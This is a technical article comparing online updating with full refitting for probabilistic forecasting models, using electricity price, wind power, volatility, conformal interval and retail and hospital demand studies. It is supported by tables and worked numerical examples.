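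Forgetting reduces the problem by shrinking the old weights. With φ = 1 − 1/365, an observation from the first fit has less than 1% of its original weight after about four and a half years. Hirsch and colleagues point out that it also has an indirect influence, because each new weight depends on coefficients that earlier weights helped to determine. I expect this influence to be small by then, but they leave bounding the error to future work.

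If the forecaster keeps the data, an occasional refit resets all the weights. Refitting the largest Student-t model in the study below took about 23 seconds for all 24 hours of the day. Adding a monthly refit to the daily updates would raise the total computing time from 3 minutes to about 10, compared with 208 minutes for daily refits. Hirsch and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Updates and refits on German prices

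The German price study measures the effect of the frozen weights directly by comparing daily updates of the 24 hourly models with daily refits on an expanding window. The first fit used 1,631 days and the test covered 534 more, although the dates Hirsch and colleagues give for the test span about 555 days. Neither method dropped or down-weighted old data, and both chose new penalties every day, so three of the usual reasons for a difference do not apply.

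The regressors included all 24 prices from the previous day, the same hour's prices over the past week, the day of the week and the residual load. Smooth curves captured the effects of the hourly residual load and of carbon, gas, coal and oil prices. In the table, "parameters modelled" is the number of parameters that depend on the regressors; the others are constant. All the models use the lasso.

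| Distribution | Parameters modelled | CRPS, refit | CRPS, update | Minutes, refit | Minutes, update | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 3.230 | 3.234 | 10.3 | 0.8 | 13 |
| Normal | 2 | 2.898 | 2.898 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 68 |
| Student-t | 1 | 2.969 | 2.986 | 78.9 | 1.1 | 72 |
| Student-t | 2 | 2.869 | 2.892 | 145.3 | 1.7 | 85 |
| Student-t | 3 | 2.863 | 2.893 | 207.8 | 3.1 | 67 |
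| Johnson's S_U | 1 | 2.958 | 3.003 | 116.1 | 1.4 | 83 |
| Johnson's S_U | 4 | 2.821 | 2.855 | 551.6 | 5.4 | 102 |

Updating raised the CRPS by 0 to 1.5%. Hirsch and colleagues found no significant difference between updating and refitting for many of the models and scores. For the Student-t model with three modelled parameters, the log scores were practically identical, at 2.954 for refits and 2.953 for updates.

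Updating even improved the coverage of some intervals. When all parameters were modelled, the normal model's 80% intervals covered 76.7% of outcomes with refits and 78.8% with updates. The Student-t model's intervals covered 74.9% with refits and 77.6% with updates. For Johnson's S_U, updating reduced coverage from 73.3% to 71.6%.

Hirsch and colleagues describe the saving in time as two to three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 to 1,000, but "one to two orders of magnitude" would describe their results better. Only one model in the table reaches a factor of 100, and the models without a penalty range from 11 to 75. The online times include the first fit, which a live forecaster needs only once. Subtracting the time of an average refit to exclude it raises the ratio from 68 to about 78 for the normal model with two modelled parameters, and from 102 to about 126 for the largest model.

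Updating saves more time when the model is more complex. Letting the variance depend on the regressors made refitting the normal model nine times slower, because the program has to keep reweighting the whole sample, while updating took less than twice as long. It also improved the CRPS by 10%, far more than was lost by updating instead of refitting any model in the table. A forecaster with only ten minutes for the back-test could refit the constant-variance model or update any of the others, all of which were more accurate.

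The choice of model can matter even more. An ensemble of four neural networks from earlier work by Marcjasz and colleagues, each predicting a whole distribution, had a CRPS of 2.598 on the same test, 8% better than the best refit in the table. It took about three hours, not counting tuning.

### When the model has too many parameters to identify

Updating worked much worse without a penalty. The table shows the results for Johnson's S_U as Hirsch and colleagues let more of its parameters depend on the regressors.

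| Parameters modelled | CRPS, refit | CRPS, update | Log score, refit | Log score, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.998 | 3.045 | 3.072 | 3.096 |
| 2 | 2.885 | 2.947 | 2.966 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 3.024 | 3.735 | 2.973 | 3.142 |
| 4 | 4.217 | above 10,000 | 2.979 | 3.184 |

Compared with refitting, updating raised the CRPS by 2% with two modelled parameters and by 24% with three. With four, updating made the forecasts useless, though it was worsening an existing weakness, since the refitted model already forecast poorly, with a CRPS about 50% higher than that of the lasso version.

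The log score barely reflects the failure. The broken model scored 3.184, which appears better than the 3.254 of an updated normal model with constant variance. The log score depends only on the density at the actual outcome, so it can miss a distribution that extends to absurd values where no outcome fell. The CRPS averages over forecast quantiles from 1% to 99%, so a single quantile in the millions makes it enormous. A forecaster who monitors such a model should check the quantiles as well as the log score.

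Rounding errors in the stored inverse probably did not cause the high CRPS. It was again above 10,000 when Hirsch and colleagues ran the model with coordinate descent and no penalty, which avoids the inverse. The lasso reduced it to 2.855. Replacing the smooth curves with straight lines reduced it further, to 2.828, although the same change made the normal and Student-t models clearly worse. A simpler equation for each parameter seems safer when there are four to estimate.

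Updating is difficult because one new observation cannot identify several parameters. Suppose a normal model with no regressors, fitted to nine days of prices, has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and the next price is 90. The mean may be too low, the variance may be too small, or the day may simply have been unusual. The table shows how the estimates change without forgetting, where "one pass" means a single regression for each equation.

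| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new price | 50.0 | 100 |
| One pass, mean first | 54.0 | 220 |
| One pass, variance first | 51.7 | 250 |
| Update run to convergence | 52.7 | 156 |
| Full refit | 54.0 | 234 |

If the program updates the mean first, the mean moves toward the new observation and leaves a smaller residual for the variance update. If it updates the variance first, the new day gets little weight and the mean barely moves. In this example, repeating the update until it converges removes the effect of the order. The result still differs from the refit, because the nine old days keep the weights they had when the variance was 100.

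The order of updates matters more when the model includes shape parameters. Heavier tails, more skewness and a larger variance can all account for one high price almost equally well, so the program's final estimates may depend on its starting values. Hirsch and colleagues observed that the parameters updated first generally changed most, and they advise particular care with the order of skewness and tail weight. Updating location, then scale, then shape is the usual order, and it at least means trying the simplest explanation first.

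Hirsch met a related problem in a model with Student-t errors. When the starting value for the degrees of freedom was too high, the estimate jumped back and forth between 2 and more than 10 billion. With very many degrees of freedom, a Student-t distribution is practically normal, so the likelihood is almost flat there and provides little information for updating the estimate. A lower starting value and a link function that keeps the degrees of freedom above 2.1 solved the problem.

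Forgetting too fast in the mean equation also distorts the variance, as the forgetting experiments showed. The order of the update makes this worse, because the program computes the new day's squared error after the mean has already moved towards the new price. With J coefficients and weights that add up to N, the error shrinks by a fraction of about J/N on average. For 50 coefficients and φ = 1 − 1/365, that is 14%. Intervals built from such errors would cover about 73% of outcomes instead of 80%, close to the 74.5% that Hirsch and colleagues measured for the normal model. This calculation is rough because the lasso drops some coefficients and part of the weight still belongs to the first fit.

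A forecaster could give the mean a longer memory. One who writes the code could also use the squared forecast error from before the update shrinks it.

### A joint distribution for all 24 hours

Separate hourly models leave out how prices move together. A battery owner who buys power at night and sells it in the evening earns the difference between two prices, and the risk in that difference depends on how the two prices are correlated. Hirsch therefore extended the method to a joint distribution of all 24 hourly prices.

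The joint model needs a covariance matrix, with 24 variances and 276 covariances. If each has its own regression, that makes 300 equations. The matrix must also be positive definite, so that no combination of hours has a negative variance, and 300 separate regressions would not guarantee this. Hirsch instead models the parts of a decomposition of the inverse matrix,

Σ⁻¹ = LᵀD⁻¹L,

where D is diagonal and L is triangular with ones on its diagonal. Any positive values in D and any values below the diagonal of L give a valid covariance matrix, so each can have a regression of its own. This is a modified Cholesky decomposition.

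To avoid estimating all 300 equations, Hirsch builds up the matrix gradually:

1. Fit the model with L equal to the identity matrix, which treats the hours as independent and needs 24 scale equations.
2. Add the 23 entries just below the diagonal, which link each hour to the one before it, and fit all the equations again.
3. Keep adding diagonals, and stop when Akaike's criterion no longer improves.

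The first added diagonal directly links only neighbouring hours, but 3 a.m. and 6 a.m. are still correlated through the hours in between. In a test on the training data, adding more diagonals barely improved the log score on held-out days, and the score began to get worse after the fourth or fifth. In the main study, the search stopped after one or two diagonals.

Updating can adapt the coefficients, but it cannot add diagonals after the first fit. If the links between hours become more complicated, the forecaster has to refit to change the structure.

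Hirsch also tried a low-rank form, in which Σ⁻¹ is a diagonal matrix plus VVᵀ and V has two columns. This form needs 72 equations and generally produced joint bands that were too narrow, probably because it does not use the natural order of the hours.

To update the model each day, the program runs the same loops as before, with one more loop over the entries of each parameter. It uses the actual second derivatives of the likelihood as weights, because their expected values can be intractable. The entries of the scale matrix depend on one another, so in the first iteration the program moves them only halfway to their new values.

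### How accurate the joint model is

Hirsch trained the models on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on the next five years. The table gives results for 2021 to 2023, which include the energy crisis. A 95% joint band should contain all 24 of a day's prices on 95% of days. The energy score is a version of the CRPS for several outcomes at once, and lower scores are better.

| Model, updated daily | CRPS | Energy score | Log score | Coverage of 95% joint bands |
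|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso for the mean, normal errors with one covariance matrix | 20.5 | 117.1 | 97.2 | 73.5% |
| Separate hourly distributions joined by a copula | 20.3 | 117.2 | 92.3 | 96.4% |
| Joint model, hours independent | 23.4 | 133.9 | 111.6 | 90.5% |
| Joint model with dependence | 26.5 | 147.5 | 88.1 | 91.2% |
| Joint model with dependence and lasso | 29.2 | 161.9 | 87.9 | 85.8% |

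A copula joins separate distributions by modeling how they depend on one another. Here the dependence model is a single correlation matrix that does not vary with the regressors, though the program updates it every day.

The joint models with dependence had the best log scores, but their CRPS was at least 30% worse than the copula's. Hirsch attributes this trade-off to the fit giving volatile days little weight when it estimates the mean, even though errors on those days raise the CRPS most. The log score also favours these models because the fit maximises it.

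For most uses I would start with the copula. It was nearly the best on CRPS and energy score, its bands had almost the right coverage, and its hourly models are easier to check. The joint model is worth the extra work if the correlations change with the weather or the day of the week and the decision depends on them.

### How to read the estimated speed-ups

Hirsch did not run daily refits of these models, so the speed-ups are estimates:

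speed-up = (time of the first fit × number of days) / total time with updates.

For the joint model with dependence and no lasso, this gives 134.6 × 1,831 / 434.25 = 567. The table shows this model and three others, with times in seconds.

| Model | First fit | Average update | Whole study | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hourly distributions | 55 | 0.30 | 599 | 169 |
| Joint, modified Cholesky | 135 | 0.16 | 434 | 567 |
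| Joint, modified Cholesky, lasso | 1,530 | 3.57 | 8,067 | 347 |
| Joint, low-rank, lasso | 2,470 | 3.81 | 9,441 | 478 |

The formula assumes that every refit takes as long as the first fit, but on an expanding window later refits take longer. The sample grows from about 1,460 days to 3,290, and its average length over the test is 1.6 times the initial length. If fitting time grows in proportion to sample length, the formula understates the speed-up by a factor of 1.6.

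Two other differences make the formula overstate the speed-up instead. A warm-started refit could skip the search for the right number of diagonals, and the first fit may be the only one that includes the time the software takes to compile its code.

The available checks of the formula give conflicting results. Hirsch's weekly refits of a joint model without lasso took more than ten hours for about 105 fits. The formula would have predicted at most nine hours, because the first fits of the three such models with dependence took between 132 and 301 seconds. For separate hourly models, the formula seems to overestimate refitting time. In the earlier study, refitting 24 similar Student-t models took an average of 7 seconds without a penalty and 23 with the lasso, compared with 55 for the first fit here. Average update times were about the same in both studies.

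Online updating is therefore plausibly a few hundred times faster than full refitting for the joint model, but the exact figures mean little. For separate hourly models, the measured ratios of 11 to 102 are a better guide than the estimate of 169. Hirsch's comparison of several refitting intervals shows more reliably what is gained from the extra computing.

### The ondil package

Hirsch, Berrisch and Ziel provide the method in ondil, a free Python package formerly named rolch. According to its PyPI page, it works with the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It offers lasso, ridge and elastic net penalties and includes the joint model. The elastic net did much worse than the lasso in the German study (for the normal model, a CRPS of 3.216 against 2.898), so the lasso is the better default.

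The forecaster chooses a distribution and the regressors for each of its parameters, then calls `fit` once on the initial sample. Each day after that, the forecaster calls `predict_distribution_parameters` once before the outcome is known and `update` once afterwards. The available distributions include the gamma and log-normal, for outcomes that must be positive, and the beta, for shares such as a wind farm's output relative to its capacity.

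The developers say the package is still in an early phase. The *ondil* page on pepy.tech lists about 10,900 total downloads and dates version 0.4.8 to May 2026. Errors can go unnoticed for longer with so few users, so checking a few updates against plain refits is especially worthwhile. The German study used version 0.3.2, so results from the current version may differ slightly.

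## Updating quantiles, volatility and prediction intervals

A forecaster who needs only a few quantiles, or an interval around an existing point forecast, does not need a regression for every parameter of the distribution. Quantile regression estimates the quantiles directly, volatility models track how widely returns vary, and conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors. Updating quantile regressions and conformal intervals can give exactly the same results as a full recalculation, while updates to volatility models are approximate.

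### Repairing a quantile regression

The 75% quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below 75% of the time. Quantile regression forecasts it as xᵀβ and chooses β to minimise the total penalty for errors. With τ = 0.75, the penalty per unit of error is τ when the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − τ when it is below. Because the penalty is three times as large for outcomes above the forecast, the best fit leaves only about a quarter of outcomes there.

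These losses aren't squared, so G and h can't replace the data. The problem is a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. With K coefficients, some best fit passes through K of the observations. The simplex method finds it by starting from a fit through any K observations and swapping one for another until no swap lowers the loss.

In the five-day example at the start, the window held 48, 54, 46, 52 and 50. With only a constant in the model, the estimated 75% quantile is 52. Then 58 arrives and 48 leaves. Raising the estimate by one unit would add 0.25 to the quantile loss for each of the three days at or below 52 and subtract 0.75 for each of the two days above it, reducing the loss by 0.75 overall. At 54, a further rise would add 1.00 and subtract only 0.75, so the repair ends there after one swap.

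Møller, Nielsen and Madsen turned this repair into an updating method in *Time-adaptive quantile regression* (2008). Once no swap can lower the loss, the fit is the best one for the current sample, so it equals a refit on that sample unless several fits tie for best.

With K regressors, the forecaster has to store the whole sample and, for each quantile, the K observations on the fit and a K × K inverse. A swap takes on the order of N·K multiplications, where N is the number of observations. *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (Jørgensen, Møller and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 hours and 20 regressors, so a swap takes roughly 100,000 multiplications for each of its 13 quantiles. The repair often needed no more than two iterations.

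### Wind power and the choice of sample

A plain rolling window can produce very large errors. When Jørgensen and colleagues shortened theirs to 192 hours, some forecasts were 10 or even 100 times the actual output. After eight calm days, the window contained no strong wind, so the fitted line extrapolated wildly when the wind picked up.

Møller, Nielsen and Madsen (2007), in *Combined Forecast and Quantile Regression*, avoid this by sorting observations into bins by forecast power. Each new observation replaces the oldest one in its bin, so data from windy hours stay in the sample through a calm spell. A refit meant to check the update must use this binned sample, not the most recent N hours.

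They tested the method on hourly data from the Danish wind farm Klim in 2003, with 300 observations per bin. The table compares it with a static model fitted once, on the first half of the data. One version of the model uses a single combined power forecast, and the other adds the three forecasts it combines. The 50% interval runs from the 25% to the 75% quantile.

| | One forecast, static | One forecast, adaptive | Four forecasts, static | Four forecasts, adaptive |
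|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 25% quantile | 455.0 | 454.4 | 453.4 | 463.2 |
| Loss, 75% quantile | 557.0 | 546.2 | 545.2 | 543.5 |
| Average interval width | 2,333 | 2,158 | 2,361 | 2,083 |
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 52.5% | 51.4% | 52.8% | 48.6% |
| Hours with crossed quantiles | 71 | 33 | 38 | 75 |
| Largest crossing | 1.2 | 1.8 | 13.5 | 479.1 |

Adapting made the intervals 5% to 12% narrower across all the models tested. It improved every 75% quantile but made most of the 25% quantiles slightly worse. Crossings, where the 25% quantile lies above the 75% quantile, can happen because the program fits each quantile separately. They became severe in the larger model, probably because 300 observations per bin are few for 21 coefficients.

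Each step took between 0.02 and 0.22 seconds of processor time. The error should be defined as the outcome minus the forecast. The 2007 text reverses the two terms, so code that follows it would return the 25% quantile when the forecaster asks for the 75% quantile.

In the 2008 article, the adaptive method also outperformed a static model for wind power on every measure. Both comparisons show the value of newer data, since a refit on the same sample would have given the same quantiles. Updates may not need to be hourly, because Hansen (2007), in *Efficient Numerical Methods for Adaptive Quantile Regression*, found that weekly ones were enough.

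In the 2025 study, Jørgensen and colleagues applied the method to 51 power forecasts derived from weather simulations. For onshore wind in western Denmark, it improved the average quantile score by 4% but made the median's MAE 3% worse. When a seldom-retrained neural network corrected the 51 forecasts first, the score improved by 19% and the MAE by 9%. For onshore wind in eastern Denmark, the MAE fell by 40% with or without the network. A benchmark built from decision trees did equally well there, so the original forecasts were evidently poor and the gain doesn't depend on this updating method.

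### Recursive estimation of volatility

Returns on shares and currencies are hard to predict, but large moves tend to follow large moves. The usual model of this is GARCH, which in its simplest form forecasts the variance of day t as

σ²_t = ω + α y²_{t−1} + β σ²_{t−1},

where y is the return. Take ω = 0.1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, with returns in per cent. If yesterday's variance was 1 and the return was 3, today's variance is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.8. The forecast therefore reacts to each return even if nobody re-estimates the three parameters.

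A refit chooses the parameters that minimise

Σ (y²_t/σ²_t + log σ²_t),

which comes from the likelihood of normally distributed returns. Nobody observes σ²_t, so the program has to compute it with the GARCH formula from a guessed starting value. This is already an approximation, but the effect of the guess fades exponentially. The greater difficulty for updating is that every past variance depends on the parameters. Changing β changes the whole series, and a refit recomputes the series for every set of parameters it tries. An update keeps only the latest variance and its derivatives, which it built up using earlier parameter values. Its result therefore differs from a refit's, for much the same reason as in distributional regression.

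*Robust Recursive Estimation of GARCH Models* (Cipra and Hendrych, 2018) treats the squared return y² as a noisy measurement of the variance σ² and applies recursive least squares. The error is y² − σ², the weight is 1/σ⁴, and the derivatives of σ² with respect to the parameters serve as the regressors. The simplest GARCH model requires storing only 18 numbers, and an update takes a few dozen multiplications. If the new parameters are negative or imply an explosive variance, the program keeps the old ones.

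Their usual forgetting factor starts at 0.95 and rises towards 1 according to

φ_new = 0.99φ + 0.01.

This removes the influence of poor starting values, but an observation that arrives at step 200 permanently keeps about half its weight. The method then behaves almost like an expanding window. A forecaster who wants it to replace a moving window should keep φ below 1.

Cipra and Hendrych prefer recursion to refitting on a moving window because refitting takes far more computation. Their simulations compare two recursive versions, so they don't measure how much accuracy the recursive approximation loses relative to refitting. One version limits the influence of outliers by capping squared returns that are far above the forecast variance, which in practice affects returns beyond about 2.2 forecast standard deviations.

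In simulations of 20,000 returns with a single outlier of 100 standard deviations halfway through, the typical deviation in the final estimate of β was 0.023 without the cap and 0.003 with it. Without the outlier, it was 0.003 for both versions. On real data, the cap prevented a jump in the parameters when the Swiss National Bank stopped limiting the franc's value against the euro in January 2015. But that move caused real losses, so a risk manager may want the variance forecast to reflect it.

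*AdaVol* (Werge and Wintenberger, 2020) takes a single gradient step for each new return, which requires computation proportional to the number of parameters. A refit repeats that work for every return in every iteration, so with 1,000 returns and 30 iterations it takes about 30,000 times as much computation. This matters most to banks, which may estimate thousands of volatility models a day.

Single steps can be unreliable because the loss from one return is often not convex, so following the gradient may not lead towards the minimum. In a simple version of the model with normal shocks, the loss is convex for only about 48% of returns. (The paper prints 52%, but that is the share for which the loss is not convex.) To stabilise the estimates, AdaVol adapts the step size for each parameter and ties the model's long-run variance to the variance of the data. Werge and Wintenberger report that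 AdaVol balances stability and adaptation well on real data.

In *Recursive Estimation of Volatility for High Frequency Financial Data*, Vejmělka and Cipra extend the recursive formulas to other kinds of GARCH models and apply them to Czech data. *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (2023) uses AdaVol in the M6 financial forecasting competition.

An up-to-date variance can't correct a distribution with the wrong shape. In *Predictive Densities for Day-Ahead Electricity Prices Using Time-Adaptive Quantile Regression*, Jónsson, Pinson and colleagues (2014) compared normal models with quantile regression on two years of Danish prices, updating both and using the same point forecasts for both. The CRPS was similar, but a test of whether the right share of outcomes fell below each quantile rejected the best normal model for 9 of 25 quantiles at the 5% level, and rejected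 the quantile regression for none, even at the 10% level. The normal model was too wide in the middle and too narrow in the tails, so a distribution with heavier tails might have reduced the difference.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction adds a margin to any point forecast based on past errors. For a 90% interval and m past errors, the margin is the kth smallest absolute error, where k is 0.9(m + 1) rounded up. With 19 errors, that is the 18th smallest. The interval covers the outcome at least 90% of the time if the past errors and the next one are equally likely to occur in any order. Time series seldom meet this condition, because large errors tend to occur close together.

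Gibbs and Candès proposed an adaptive rule in 2021 that changes the miss rate used to pick the margin. Let p be that rate, and let m now be 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. For a target of 10%,

p_new = p + η(0.10 − m),

where η is the step size. A miss lowers p, which usually widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly.

Suppose the 19 past errors are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19 euros, and η is 0.05. To keep the example short, the list of errors stays the same throughout.

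| Step | p | Margin | Forecast | Interval | Outcome | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 18 | 60 | 42 to 78 | 85, miss | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 19 | 70 | 51 to 89 | 75, hit | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 19 | 72 | 53 to 91 | 95, miss | 1.5% |

The next margin would be the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which does not exist, so the rule returns an unbounded interval. A smaller η makes this less likely but slows the response to real changes. Zaffran and colleagues addressed this choice in 2022 by combining several versions of the rule.

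The program stores the recent errors and one value of p, or two if it adjusts each end of the interval separately. Updating p takes a single addition, and finding the margin requires searching the stored errors. This gives the same result as replaying the rule over the whole history, provided the forecasts and settings are the same.

### What the coverage guarantee promises

Adding up the rule over T steps gives

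average miss rate = 10% + (p at the start − p at the end) / (ηT).

When p falls to 0 or below, the interval is unbounded, so the next outcome is a hit and p rises. When p reaches 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and p falls. Because p stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero for any data. With η = 0.005, the miss rate after 2,400 steps must lie between about 2.5% and 10.9%.

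This guarantee covers only the long-run average. It doesn't ensure 90% coverage tomorrow, during a volatile week or on windy days, and it doesn't limit the width of the intervals. Issuing an unbounded interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would give exactly 90% coverage but no useful information. The proof also covers only forecasts one step ahead. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) lists no established guarantee for this rule at longer horizons, where each error becomes known several steps late.

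They tested 90% intervals up to an hour ahead on 15-minute electricity prices in five Australian regions in April 2026. The market operator supplied the point forecasts. In the table, the plain method takes quantiles of the last 192 errors (two days), and the adaptive rule uses the same number of errors with η = 0.005. Widths are in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Region | Coverage, plain | Coverage, adaptive | Median width, plain | Median width, adaptive | Unbounded adaptive intervals |
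|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 90.5% | 89.9% | 49.6 | 50.1 | no |
| Queensland | 90.8% | 89.9% | 43.6 | 40.9 | yes |
| South Australia | 87.5% | 89.9% | 87.1 | 102.9 | yes |
| Tasmania | 89.7% | 89.8% | 30.6 | 30.6 | yes |
| Victoria | 89.8% | 89.9% | 38.5 | 40.4 | yes |

The adaptive rule kept coverage almost exactly on target everywhere, which helped most in South Australia. Elsewhere the plain method was already close to the target, because a two-day history adapts quickly. In New South Wales, the plain method also had the better Winkler score (89.1 against 94.7). This score adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width, so lower is better.

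The intervals became unbounded because of the program's settings. The program adjusted each end of the interval separately, with a target miss rate of 5%. Ten misses in quick succession at one end reduce p from 5% to about 0.3%, which is too low to calculate a margin from 192 errors. In a market with legal price limits, the forecaster can replace the missing bound with the legal limit without losing coverage.

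Other rules adjust the margin itself. One of these, conformal PID control, had the best Winkler score in New South Wales for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and the worst for forecasts an hour ahead. AcMCP, which also uses the relationship between errors at different horizons, had the narrowest average intervals in all five regions, with coverage of about 89%.

### What the 346-fold speed-up measures

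Wang and Girolimetto also timed their software on the last day of April, when 96 new prices arrived in 24 hourly batches. Rebuilding the intervals for four methods took about 39 seconds per batch. Extending the existing ones produced identical intervals in 0.11 seconds, about 346 times faster.

Both procedures looked up the market operator's published forecasts instead of refitting a forecasting model. Repeating those look-ups took only 15 of the 943 seconds. The rest was spent recalculating intervals, with AcMCP alone taking about 28 seconds per batch. If forecasters used their own model, an extension would still call the forecasting function at every new step, and if that function refits the model, each refit would take as long as before.

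The rebuild also recalculates every interval since the start of the month. This is unnecessary in live use, where the next plain interval needs only the latest 192 errors. The timing is a good reason to store the calibration state, but it does not measure the computation needed to keep the point forecasts up to date.

### Good coverage around a stale forecast

Suppose a model's errors are spread evenly between −5 and 5 euros. Its MAE is 2.5 euros, and a margin of ±4.5 euros gives 90% coverage. Then prices rise by 20 euros and the model stays the same, so its errors lie between 15 and 25 euros.

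| After the price rise | MAE | 90% interval around the point forecast | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale model, old margin | 20 | −4.5 to +4.5 | 9 |
| Stale model, updated margin | 20 | −24 to +24 | 48 |
| Stale model, each end updated separately | 20 | +15.5 to +24.5 | 9 |
| Refitted model | 2.5 | −4.5 to +4.5 | 9 |

With the old margin, the interval misses every outcome. Updating the margin restores 90% coverage, but a forecaster who monitors only coverage would not notice that the interval has become more than five times wider and that the point forecast is still 20 euros too low.

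Updating each end separately uses the sign of the errors, so it recovers the narrow interval, which now lies entirely above the point forecast. The forecaster could move the point forecast to the middle of the interval, but this correction works only because every price rose by the same amount. If the effect of wind on prices had changed instead, the error would vary with the weather, and the forecaster would have to update or refit the model itself.

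## Deciding how often to update or refit

The simplest way to save computing is to refit less often. A forecaster who refits every month instead of every day does about a thirtieth of the fitting and needs no updating code. Whether this works better than online updating depends on how quickly the parameters go out of date, which several studies have measured by refitting the same models on different schedules.

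### What stays fixed between refits

Exponential smoothing, a standard method for business forecasts, can be brought up to date at three levels. In its simplest form, the forecast is a level that moves part of the way towards each outcome:

new level = old level + α (outcome − old level).

With α = 0.2, a level of 50 and an outcome of 58, the new level is 51.6. Calculating it refreshes the model's state and takes one multiplication. Re-estimating α from past data updates a parameter. Deciding whether the model also needs a trend or a weekly pattern repeats model selection, which usually takes longest because the program has to fit every candidate.

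Whether a quantity is called a state or a parameter is partly a naming convention. Once the history is long, updating a smoothed level with α = 0.2 is the same calculation as updating an average with a forgetting factor of φ = 0.8. A regression on yesterday's price gets much of the same effect from each new input, even when its coefficients stay fixed. A model described as needing "no retraining" may therefore still follow the latest data, or it may ignore them.

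### Retraining on thousands of retail series

Zanotti tested retraining schedules on ten global models, which learn from all the series together and then forecast each one. The ten were a linear regression, four tree-based methods and five neural networks. The data were 28,298 daily Walmart series from the M5 forecasting competition and 15,053 weekly series from the VN1 competition, which covers mostly online sellers. Two of the slower models ran only on the weekly data.

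Over a one-year test, the models issued new forecasts at every step, 28 days ahead for the daily series and 13 weeks ahead for the weekly series, but were retrained only on a set schedule. The retraining intervals ranged from 7 to 180 days for the daily series and from 1 to 26 weeks for the weekly series, and one schedule included no retraining. Each retraining was a full refit on an expanding window with the same hyperparameters.

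| | Daily series (M5) | Weekly series (VN1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent schedule | every 7 days | every week |
| Point accuracy with rarer retraining | practically unchanged | often slightly better |
| Quantile accuracy with rarer retraining | gradually worse, by up to 5–6% | better at first, then worse from about 4 weeks |
| Best interval for point forecasts | 3–4 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
| Best interval for quantiles | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

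For most models, never retraining raised the point error by less than 5%. The exception was CatBoost, a tree-based method whose accuracy varied more. Zanotti attributes the small losses to fairly stable demand in both datasets. The best intervals are somewhat optimistic because they come from the test results. The study also can't show what daily retraining would add, because the most frequent schedule it tested on the daily series was weekly.

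The quantiles came from conformal prediction, with margins based on errors in a validation period. If the program recalculated those margins only when it retrained the model, some of the loss in quantile accuracy came from outdated margins. The forecaster could then recover that lost accuracy by updating only the margins, which takes almost no computation.

Monthly retraining reduced computing time by about 75% for many models, mostly because it cut the number of fits from 52 a year to 13. But for neural networks on the daily data, the saving levelled off at about 50% no matter how rarely Zanotti retrained them, because the program still had to produce 364 rounds of forecasts for 28,298 series. If forecasting takes half the total computing time, monthly retraining can save only about 38%, and for some networks it saved less than 30%.

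Zanotti also estimated costs for a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 shops, at $3.50 per hour of computing. Forecasting daily sales for a year would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with no retraining. These figures are rough because they come from scaling the computing time per series up to a billion series.

### Stable forecasts and ensembles

Retraining can also change forecasts that planners have already used. If a shop orders Friday's stock on Monday, a very different forecast on Tuesday may force it to change the order. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) measured such revisions on M5, VN1 and 2,557 daily series from M4, an earlier competition that covered finance, industry and other fields.

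The measure compares two successive forecasts for the same date. If a is the new forecast, b is the old one and h is the number of steps ahead, the average percentage change is

200/(h − 1) × Σ |a − b| / (|a| + |b|).

Raising Friday's forecast from 100 to 110 counts as a 9.5% change. The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would make the measure become extremely large when the two forecasts are nearly equal.

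Less frequent retraining kept the point forecasts about as stable or made them more stable, much more so for CatBoost and two of the networks. The quantiles' stability hardly changed on the daily data. Zanotti recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily series and at intervals of up to 8 weeks for weekly ones.

A forecast that never changes is perfectly stable even if it is inaccurate, so stability is most useful for choosing between schedules with similar accuracy. Some revisions reflect no new information, because each refit of a neural network from scratch starts from different random weights. Small online updates might avoid these revisions, but Zanotti tested only full refits.

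Refitting an ensemble takes more computation because every member needs retraining. In *The cost of ensembling*, moving from weekly to fortnightly retraining saved about a third of the computing time on M5, though the percentage saved shrank as the ensemble grew. Retraining less often again reduced accuracy only slightly. Without any retraining, ensembles of the fastest models had point errors less than 2% higher on M5 and less than 3% higher on VN1.

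The choice of models affected computing time more than the retraining schedule did. On M5, XGBoost, a tree-based model, had a scaled error of 0.739 on its own and took 15,417 seconds. Averaging its forecasts with those of the next most accurate model gave an error of 0.741 and took 59,846 seconds. Dropping the second model would have saved far more time than retraining both only every two weeks. Larger ensembles did improve the quantile forecasts. The best four-model ensemble reduced the quantile loss from 0.246 to 0.241, but took six times as long to compute.

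### Daily demand at hospitals

Vollmer and colleagues compared refitting intervals of 1 to 730 days at two London emergency departments. St Mary's averages 208 arrivals a day and Charing Cross 106. The table gives the MAE, in patients, over a two-year test.

| Days between refits | 1 | 7 | 30 | 60 | 365 | 730 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Mary's, linear regression | 14.27 | 14.33 | 14.50 | 14.47 | 14.34 | 14.60 |
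| St Mary's, random forest | 14.55 | 14.66 | 15.08 | 15.02 | 14.76 | 14.73 |
| Charing Cross, linear regression | 10.59 | 10.62 | 10.84 | 10.86 | 10.80 | 10.59 |
| Charing Cross, random forest | 10.93 | 11.08 | 11.21 | 11.21 | 11.49 | 11.51 |

A linear regression fitted once and used for two years was 2% worse than one refitted daily at St Mary's and equally good at Charing Cross. A random forest fitted once was up to 5% worse. In three of the four rows, refitting monthly gave a higher error than refitting once a year. Ageing parameters can't explain this, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise. The inputs included the previous day's arrivals and the average for the past week, so even the models that were never refitted used recent demand.

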